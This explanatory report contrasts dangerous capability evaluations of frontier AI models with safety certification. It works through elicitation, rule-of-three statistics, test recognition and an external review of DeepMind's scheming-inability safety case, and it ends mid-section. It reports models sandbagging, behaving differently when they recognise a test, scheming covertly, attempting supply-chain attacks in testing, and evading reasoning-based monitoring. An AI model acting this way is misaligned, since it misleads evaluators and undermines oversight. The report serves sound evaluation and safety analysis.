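# When passing a dangerous capability evaluation is mistaken for a safety certification

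## What a dangerous capability evaluation is and what a safety certificate is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. It can write software, explain laboratory methods and carry out long tasks on a computer, and some of these skills would also help someone write malware or grow a pathogen. Developers therefore test for a handful of these skills before releasing a model, and in some countries a government body does too. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can cause, or help someone cause, a specified kind of severe harm. These evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to operate without human direction.

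Developers began to publish policies for dangerous capability evaluations only in 2023, and in November of that year the UK government launched an institute to run its own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that 12 companies published or updated such a policy in 2025, and that companies and governments "partially rely" on evaluations when they make highly consequential decisions about releases. Those decisions also depend on which safeguards the developer has built, who will get access, and how much market share the developer would lose by delaying.

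The result of a dangerous capability evaluation covers only a narrow question. A board member, a hospital's purchasing department or a journalist may read it as a finding that the model is safe, which is what many people expect a certificate to mean. Following a test from start to finish and then looking at what certifiers do shows how much an evaluation result differs from a certificate.

### One model, from threat to release

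Suppose a company has trained a model named Larch and wants to release it next month. Larch and its scores are fictitious, but the procedure follows *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024 by the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute.

The testers start by choosing a threat, which includes a person, a target and a route. In this case, someone with no training in hacking wants to break into a regional hospital's network and hold its files to ransom. The testers then work out which stages of the attack this person could not manage alone, because those are the barriers that a model might remove. The company uses this analysis to set its capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which its policy calls for added safeguards or a halt. Larch will cross the threshold if it can take a novice through such an attack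 from start to finish.

The threshold is described in words, so the testers have to choose which test results would count as crossing it. They decide that Larch crosses it if it solves half of 60 professional-level hacking tasks, or if it gets all the way through a simulated hospital network even once. Companies do not always decide this before testing. In 2024 the institute said it was still working towards setting these results in advance for every threshold.

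Testers can't have Larch attack a working hospital, so they use proxy tasks. Many are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a tester hides a piece of text in a target computer system and the model must break in to find it. This makes scoring automatic. A more informative test would give one group of beginners Larch and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each got. Such studies are slow, and the company runs this one only if the quick tests raise concern. The choice of tasks also matters a good deal, because the institute found that models' performance varied greatly from one area of hacking to another. A low score in one area is therefore a poor guide to the rest.

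The next step is elicitation, in which testers use prompts, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. On its first run, Larch solves 9 of the 60 tasks. The testers read the transcripts and notice that it often chose the right command but wrote it in a format their software could not read. They fix the format, rewrite the prompts, add tools and find wordings that get around the model's refusals. They do this on separate practice tasks so that rehearsal does not inflate the final score. On the second run, the same model solves 21 of the 60 tasks.

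Something similar happened when US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British institutes, tested OpenAI's o1 shortly before its release. The model had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adapted their software, but still expected users with more time to discover further techniques. The score also depended on the scoring rule. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% if one success in ten attempts was enough, and 35% on the average single attempt.

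Larch scored 21 out of 60 (35%) and never got through the simulated network. It is below the threshold, so the inquiry probably stops there. In 2024 the UK institute described three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, a week or two of testing with some manual effort, and several weeks of intensive expert probing. A worrying or surprising result at one tier triggers the next, so a model that looks unremarkable in the first few days may never face the harder tests. The institute listed as an open question how often the lighter tests miss what the more intensive ones would find.

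Executives read the results and release Larch. The company publishes a system card, a document that reports a model's tests and the developer's decision to release it. According to Bengio and colleagues, as of early 2026 there was no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### Three results that all count as a pass

Larch passed in the simplest sense, by scoring below the threshold. More generally, a model passes if the tester's rules allow its release given its result, and models with quite different results can pass.

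A model above the threshold can also pass if the developer adds safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse of a capability the model has, such as refusal training, filters or restricted access. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was the company's first model to reach its Critical threshold for cyber capability, as Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for monitoring and other layers to catch. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, concluded that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems, though the model did not succeed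 against fully hardened targets. "Astra passed" is therefore a claim about its safeguards, since its capability did reach the threshold.

For several models released in 2025, developers had not shown whether the model was above or below the threshold for dangerous capability. Bengio and colleagues describe developers that added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons.

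Company risk labels do little to clarify the distinction. In the 2025 policies that Bengio and colleagues tabulated, a "High" rating meant that Meta would not release the model, whereas OpenAI used the same rating for models that required safeguards and security controls.

The last sort of pass is a government review that ends without an objection. Its value depends on who did the testing and whether they could have stopped anything. Developers test their own models and have the fullest access. Developers and governments also bring in outside evaluators. For example, the UK institute worked with the security firm Trail of Bits on cyberattacks and with Faculty AI on ways to get around safeguards. State institutes are the third group of testers. Paul Sandle of Reuters reported in 2026 that, according to the responsible minister, the UK institute had pre-release access to almost every frontier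 model from a Western company.

Access is not a veto, however. A member of Parliament asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that the institute judged a serious risk for weapons of mass destruction. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister's written answer, pointed to procurement law, to legislation on dangerous chemicals and pathogens, and to the institute's partnership with the laboratories. It named no power to block the release. When a reviewer has no power to refuse, its silence is weak evidence of anything. (The American arrangements of 2026 differ and need their own account.)

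### What a certificate is

ISO/IEC 17000 is the international standard that sets the vocabulary for "conformity assessment", which means demonstrating that a thing meets specified requirements. Its central term is attestation. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a page from a European data-infrastructure project that reproduces the 2020 definition, describes attestation as deciding that a thing has been shown to meet its requirements and issuing a statement to that effect. According to a note to the definition, the statement conveys assurance but does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as attestation by a third party. When the maker of a product issues the statement, it is called a declaration.

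Testing is separate from certification. Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches*, which follows the 2004 edition of the standard, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object by a specified technical procedure. A certifier may order tests and rely on them, but the test report is not the certificate, because someone still has to compare the results with the requirements, decide whether the object meets them, and put their name on the decision.

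*Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), frames the scheme as four questions: how should the product perform, how do we know it performs, who says so, and what about next week? Larch's evaluation partly answers the second question. It barely addresses the first, because a capability threshold marks a level of danger at which the company must act, not how a safe model behaves. The company itself answers the third, and no one is required to answer the fourth by showing that the result still holds later.

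The vocabulary also covers what happens to a certificate after it is issued. ISO (2020) added terms for impartiality, independence, expiry and restoration to the standard, and the glossary of ONAC, Colombia's accreditation body, lists scope of attestation, surveillance, suspension and withdrawal. In this report, a certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product meets a published standard, with a defined scope and a way to withdraw the statement. Real schemes vary in how many of these features they have.

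| | Dangerous capability evaluation | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A few kinds of severe harm, on the tasks the testers chose | A named product or process, against stated requirements |
| Published criteria | Thresholds differ between companies; the UK institute keeps its methods confidential | A standard that buyers and critics can read |
| Independence | Often the developer itself; outsiders depend on the access it grants | A third party, by definition |
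| Duration | One version of the model, at one time | Until expiry, where the scheme sets a date |
| Surveillance | Retesting if someone chooses to do it | Repeat checks as a condition of the certificate |
| Withdrawal | No certificate to withdraw; the developer may restrict the model, but cannot recall weights it has published | The issuer can suspend, withdraw or restore the certificate |

There is a sensible reason for the secrecy in the second row. AI Safety Institute (2024), a statement of the UK body's approach, explains that developers could manipulate the results if they knew the methods. A certificate, however, is useful to strangers because they can look up what it required. The UK institute publishes results for some of the models it tests, but outsiders cannot count on seeing the results for a particular model. When asked in Parliament whether the institute had early access to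 the newest models of four named companies, Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on testing.

A safety certificate shows that a product met the certificate's requirements, but it doesn't prove the product is safe, because those requirements may be poor. Outsiders can still find out what the issuer checked, and the issuer can withdraw the certificate.

### The institute that declined to certify

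The UK AI Safety Institute has declined to act as a certifier since it was founded, although it looks more like one than anyone else in the field. It is independent of the developers, has a large technical staff, and sees models early. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute's tests would not aim to designate any particular system "safe" and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. In February 2024 the institute repeated both points, adding that its tests were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that it was not a regulator. That October it explained that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification.

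These statements rule out calling a system "safe" but do not mention "unsafe", and the institute has always presented its work as an early warning of danger. In their disclaimer on the o1 test, US AISI and UK AISI went further and told readers not to take the results as an indication of *whether* a system was "safe or appropriate for release", which excludes a verdict in either direction.

The institute still appears to refuse to designate systems safe. All these documents remain online, and the October 2024 article now carries a note about the institute's change of name in February 2025, so the institute has edited the page since and left the passage on certification alone. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its posts up to late October 2026, includes no announcement of a certification scheme. The introduction to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025,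 does not mention designating systems safe, but it warns that the tests do not capture every factor in real-world impact and may underestimate what models can do at their best. In 2026, after testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks without active defenders, the institute wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model would be able to attack well-defended systems. Someone who reads only the recent reports will find these specific caveats but may never see the general statement that the institute does not designate systems safe.

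### From "not observed" to "approved"

The mistaken inference goes from "not observed in these tests" to "not capable", then to "not dangerous", "safe", and finally "approved". Each step requires a premise that the evaluation did not supply. People seldom write out all the steps. They start with the first statement and speak as though they had established the last.

A null result means that the testers did not observe the harmful behaviour or capability. Concluding that the model is incapable requires assuming that they tried everything a determined user would try, on a broad enough set of tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling of a model's abilities. In 2026 it found that lifting the usual caps on computing power changed the capability it measured. Abilities also grow after release, as outsiders build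 better software around a model. In late 2024, such additions raised the average success rate on one software-engineering benchmark by almost 40%. A model might also underperform on purpose. The institute found that models could sometimes do this when prompted to, though as of December 2025 it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. A null result therefore needs careful interpretation even before any statistics are considered.

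Even if Larch cannot guide a novice through the attack, it may still save an experienced criminal a week of work, and the threshold concerned only novices. Harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to attack hospitals and how well hospitals defend themselves. US AISI and UK AISI said of o1 that their findings were a partial assessment of capabilities, and that judging the size and probability of a risk would require a range of other factors. Concluding that a model is not dangerous because it lacks one capability requires a threat model that covers the other attackers and the other routes to harm.

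The step from "not dangerous" to "safe" uses two different meanings of danger. The evaluation covered a few catastrophes, but a hospital that wants to use Larch for discharge letters cares whether it invents dosages, which no hacking test measures. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models given extra training to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as offering unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported a view that tests without standardised methods cannot support calling a model safe or unsafe, but also advised businesses to consider the institute's findings when choosing a vendor. A buyer can accept that view and still use a finding, provided it concerns the buyer's intended use. Justifying the step to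 "safe" would take a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An evaluation can be part of that evidence.

The chain does not apply to models that cross a threshold, because the testers did observe the capability. Anyone who calls GPT-6 Astra safe because it was released skips the chain's first steps and relies on safeguards whose strength has to be assessed separately.

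Finally, a model can be "approved" only by somebody with the authority to approve it. The transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that in February Baroness Chakrabarti put it to Narayan that, unlike medicines, AI had no prior approval regime in the UK. He answered that in most cases regulators assess compliance after release, and that the government had built the institute to assess models and help reduce their risks beforehand. He thought this an appropriate starting position. A British customer may therefore hear, correctly, that the government tested a model before launch, but no British authority has approved the model as safe. Even official permission can rest on less than the public supposes. For example, US regulators give a medical device 510(k) clearance, which lets it onto the market, because it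 is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold.

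## What a clean test result can and cannot establish

Testers who get a null result can use simple probability to get a good estimate of how often the model does something harmful. The same calculation is a poor guide to whether the model can do it at all, because a model may fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its abilities.

### 520 prompts without a harmful answer

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a proportion p of requests of some kind, such as requests for help making a poison. The chance that it answers one such request harmlessly is 1 − p. If the answers are independent, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^n.

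Testers can also use the formula in reverse to get an upper limit on p from a clean test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. The chance of a clean run, (1 − p)^520, is 5% when p is about 0.57%, or one request in 174. At any higher rate, a clean run would be less likely than that, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 0.57%.

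There is a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

The limit does not rule out any lower rate. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of such prompts would still have about a 59% chance of giving none across all 520. Over a million requests of the same kind, it would give about 1,000 harmful answers.

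| True rate of harmful answers | Harmful answers per million such requests | Chance that 520 prompts all come out clean | Prompts needed to cut the chance of a clean run to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

How much 1,000 harmful answers matter depends on what they contain. Insults would be a minor problem, but if even a few of the answers are workable instructions for growing a pathogen, the developer has released something dangerous after a clean test.

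Tests of long tasks involve far fewer attempts, so they set much looser upper limits on a model's success rate. Larch, the fictitious model from the opening of this account, never got through the simulated hospital network. If it failed all of ten attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate would be about 26%, and a criminal could make more than ten attempts.

### Where a clean result is strong evidence

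Kaur's paper partly defends safety benchmarks against critics who think they are nearly worthless. Its main tool is the likelihood ratio, the probability of a result if the model is risky divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result doesn't help distinguish a risky model from an acceptable one. The further the ratio for a clean result falls below 1, the stronger the evidence that the model is acceptable.

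For a risky model with harm rate a and an acceptable one with rate b, the likelihood ratio after n clean prompts is [(1 − a)/(1 − b)]^n. Kaur usually sets b at half of a, because halving is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. If the risky model produces a harm 1% of the time and the acceptable one 0.5% of the time, the ratio after 520 clean prompts is about 0.07. Someone who started at even odds should then put the chance of having the risky model at about 7%.

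That is a large change in the odds from a modest test. A clean run of 138 prompts would have halved them, and 458 would have cut them tenfold. Of the eight public test suites Kaur examined, seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to catch a 1% rate 95% of the time. Outsiders should take a developer's report of a clean run seriously if a bad model would produce the harm this often and the test prompts are a fair sample of the requests they care about.

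Kaur also finds that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts, the two are equally strong when the risky model's failure rate is about 0.13%. Above that rate the clean run is stronger, and at 1% it is 1.4 times as strong. This is correct but less surprising than it sounds, because a model with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the safer model. Kaur notes that a single failure starts to favour the safer model at a rate of about 0.27%. Only between 0.13% and 0.27% is a clean run stronger than a single failure that is itself evidence of danger.

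### Where a longer test stops helping

The same 520 prompts provide little evidence about rarer harms. If the risky model's rate is 0.1% and the acceptable one's is 0.05%, the likelihood ratio after a clean run is 0.77, which lowers the probability that the model is the risky one only from 50% to about 44%. For each tenfold drop in the rates, equally strong evidence takes about ten times as many prompts.

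Kaur assumes that nobody could run more than 100,000 independent prompts, and calculates the rate below which even a clean run of that length would fail to halve the odds. That rate is about 0.0014%, or one request in 72,000. Below it, no benchmark within that limit can provide informative evidence of safety by that standard, however varied its prompts are. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons-related harm is this rare, since nobody has good measurements.

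The exact boundary depends on Kaur's choices. A developer who could run ten million independent prompts would lower it a hundredfold, though writing that many independent prompts would be hard. Changing the comparison helps less, because even if the acceptable model never produced the harm, testers would still need about half as many prompts as before.

How far a clean result should lower the odds of danger depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is dangerous and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs the odds of danger to fall to one in 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% rate, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The largest suite in Kaur's audit has 2,100 prompts.

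Testers can avoid this by using a test that a risky model is much more likely to fail than an acceptable one. Suppose a team of experts would extract the harmful behaviour from 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team cannot extract it, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm with a 0.1% rate.

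A team that breaks into almost every model is less useful. If it would succeed against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure is two thirds as likely with a risky model as with an acceptable one, which is weak evidence that the model is acceptable. If the two percentages are equal, its failure is no evidence at all. Developers often report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked, but nobody can judge how much a failed attack shows without knowing how the same attackers would have done against an acceptable model.

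Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations, and real testers would have to estimate their own. To estimate the first, they need a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous capability, and they need to measure how often their procedure detects it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. The second percentage is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. I expect that publishing the detection rate would be the easiest way to improve current reporting.

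### Prompts that are not independent

These figures assume independent trials, but the prompts in real test sets are not independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would then have a clean run roughly 86% of the time instead of 59%. The correction is approximate, but clustering always makes a clean run more likely.

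Similarly, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has made one attempt. Counting each message as a separate attempt would make the null result look far stronger than it is.

Published results do not always make clear which unit was counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report counted only the affected prompts. A reader cannot calculate the rate per response from the published figures, and that rate matters because users receive responses.

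The prompts also have to resemble the requests the model will receive in use. If they do not, even a million clean answers establish no upper limit on the rate of harm in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary users. A test of misuse should resemble what attackers send, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare such a test with.

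### From "failed" to "cannot"

The rate of harmful answers depends on the model's tools, its instructions and the person using it, as well as on the model itself. Larch's score more than doubled after its testers improved its setup. If they had run 6,000 tasks with the first setup, they would have measured a badly configured model very precisely. Before testers can conclude from a model's failure that it lacks a capability, they need a separate argument that their elicitation was good enough.

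An older case shows how large the gap can be. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in a cybersecurity benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which elicitation mattered much more than model version on certain tasks.

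The gap persists in newer models, though it varies a great deal by task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They raised the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) well above the usual limits, let models summarise their earlier work to save space, and allowed them to submit an answer many times.

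Raising the token budget from one million to ten million lifted scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The team used only 12 of the problems, so this gain amounts to between one and two more problems solved. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the gain was 11.9 points. Gains on both tests varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a budget about 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test, also added 0.3 points.

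Hacking was one of the areas where more effort kept improving results. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so the team did not find the limit of any model's ability. The software told each model whether it had succeeded. This made the test easier than an exam but somewhat like a real attack, since an intruder usually knows when a break-in has worked. The team deliberately used simple methods, and an attacker with specialised tools might get further.

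McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores as a curve against the amount of compute used. A curve that flattens early is some evidence that more compute spent the same way would not help. If the curve is still rising when testing reaches its compute limit, the testers have shown only what the model failed to do within that limit. The team also found that newer models made better use of large compute budgets, so a developer who keeps the same limit from one generation to the next may underestimate each new model's capabilities by more than it did the previous model's.

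### Models that recognise a test

Testers also need the model to behave in a test as it would elsewhere. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

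The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound because they told the models what to look for. A model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested. Many of the test records were also short questions and answers, which don't look much like ordinary conversation.

It is less clear how knowing about a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave, which suggests that recognising the test had improved its conduct. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were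 being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and acting differently, though it examined the behavioural effect in depth in just one open model.

Reading the transcripts does not settle whether a model recognised a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether the model's aims match its developer's intentions) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

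Most of this research is about how models choose to behave. The corresponding worry in a capability test is that a model might deliberately underperform, and adding more questions of the same kind would not correct for that.

### The assumptions behind a conclusion

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities. The testers must have considered all the relevant threats, their proxy tasks must be valid, and their elicitation must be adequate.

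A proxy is valid here only if a model that fails it is also unable to do the real thing. Larch's hacking tasks would not meet that standard if Larch could fail all of them and still help the attacker get into the hospital by writing a convincing email to the help desk.

Developers also use tests to judge whether they can safely train a stronger model, and *Declare and Justify* adds seven assumptions for this use. Testers must have foreseen the threats from the next generation and identified warning-sign abilities that have to appear before the dangerous ones. They need valid proxies for those warning-sign abilities and good enough elicitation to find them. The gap between the warning signs and the dangerous abilities must be long enough for a test to fall inside it. Testers must also track everything that makes models more capable, and their forecasts must be accurate. Barnett and Thiergart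 thought several of these assumptions could not be justified at the time. They proposed that regulators make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and halt development if the defence was inadequate.

Their companion paper points out that success in a test proves a model can do at least that much, but failure doesn't set an upper bound on its ability, because someone may find a better method. When the concern is misuse, however, testers need only get more out of the model than likely attackers could. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without refusal training or by training the model further on the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or someone steals them.

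If a procedure reliably detects a capability in models known to have it, its failure to detect that capability in a new model is good evidence that the new model lacks it, as Kaur's calculation shows. Barnett and Thiergart therefore go a little too far in treating such failures as weak evidence in general. But the inference works only for capabilities that someone thought to test, and only if the new model responds to the procedure as the known ones did.

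### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case that stated assumptions like these explicitly. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. To do so, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded from the results that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

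*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that spent about four person-months looking for faults in DeepMind's argument. The reviewers first questioned the assumption that a model under ordinary oversight would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm. They pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth, and to a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes.

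Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which was losses above $1 billion, or at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both events were also accidents, so they count more against the safety case's main claim, which covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, than against its narrower argument about scheming.

The criticism of the proxy tasks is harder to answer. Nine of the eleven awareness tests measured whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests, which is the same problem as with clustered prompts. A model might also fail these tests because it is bad at using tools, even if it understands its situation well. The reviewers judged that the results moderately support the claim that the model does not reliably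 show the tested behaviours, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the awareness that would matter in use. They reached the same conclusions about stealth.

DeepMind had already acknowledged many of the weaknesses. It noted that its tests might be too specific, that some failures could be due to poor elicitation or the model recognizing the test, and that it had few human results for comparison. The reviewers objected that DeepMind kept its conclusion without measuring the remaining risk or explaining why that risk was acceptable.

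They held the document to the standard of a decision to deploy a model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. If it was mainly a research paper, some of their complaints, such as the absence of a full hazard log, are about things it was not meant to provide. Their objection about the nine similar tests holds in either case. Their verdicts on the evidence are also judgements, which they chose not to quantify.

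DeepMind clarified its headline claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review includes no reply from the company.

### What a pass leaves untested

Even when testers do good work on the threats they chose, a pass leaves at least four matters open:

- Other threats, and other parts of the same threat. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. Models with similar hazardous knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted pressure to share it, and those that resisted best did not give less usable answers when they gave in. The tests left out long-running autonomous agents and output other than text.
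- Other configurations. A customer may give the model more computing time, new tools, a memory that lasts between sessions or access to private files. DeepMind's stealth tests mainly covered the model by itself, while its awareness tests mostly ran in a single session.
- Later versions. Developers update models between major releases, and evidence about one version does not automatically carry over to the next. DeepMind meant its safety case to cover immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers found no measurable conditions that would end its validity sooner.
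- Reliability in ordinary use. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who accepts a coding assistant's plausible change to a server's settings, which later brings down a cloud service used by hospitals and airlines. The assistant in this scenario needs no hidden aims and no dangerous skill beyond writing code.

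## How developers and evaluators report a pass

Developers know about most of these limits and describe many of them in their system cards, but few people outside the field will read one. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, the biology results alone run from page 7 to page 22, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Most people learn the result from an announcement or a news story with room for a sentence or two about safety, so what they believe depends on which qualifications it includes.

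### Claude Mythos 5.2 and biology

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser ones, and organisations must apply to use it. Anthropic's policy sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones.

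Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's main biology results. Teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on a research scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

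Other results were less alarming. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at literature review and computational analysis but poor at judging novelty, and did not place it above CB-2.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reduces this to a sentence about Fable's safeguards, "which allows us to make it available to all users". The sentence is right that Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone because the safeguards block certain requests, not because the underlying model is weak. But it omits how much more useful the model had become to biologists, and that Anthropic had to make a judgement about the higher threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, two months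 earlier, Anthropic held the same judgement about CB-2 only "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic used looser wording in June, when it released Fable 5, the first model of this class for the general public, and described it as "made safe for general use". SecurityWeek reported the company's statement that such a model had for the first time been "deemed safe enough" for widespread access. The safeguards covered less than either phrase suggested. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Fable 5 handed certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

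Small changes of wording between system cards can also be hard to follow. In June, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 first gave the risk from the model's alignment as "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" after release, according to the card's change log. In September, it judged the risk for Fable 5.1 to be "low rather than very low". A customer who had read only the uncorrected June summary would have seen "low" both times and missed that Anthropic's assessment had worsened.

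### GPT-6 Astra and hacking

OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra became more definite as the release approached. In August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. By 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

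In this case, the launch material and the press both included the alarming part of the result. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, in expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits for them.

Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the model was limited for now to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws. The full headline of Fadilpašić's (2026) *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* adds that the company "releases it anyway". The first headline implies that the safeguards work, while the second gives them little weight. Neither states how often Astra refuses people who try to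 trick it, which would help a reader choose between them.

The system card contains another qualification, which the phrase "in check" omits. InfoQ noted that the card reports a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. To the extent that OpenAI's monitoring depends on that reasoning, the decline weakens a safeguard the release relies on.

### Release above a threshold

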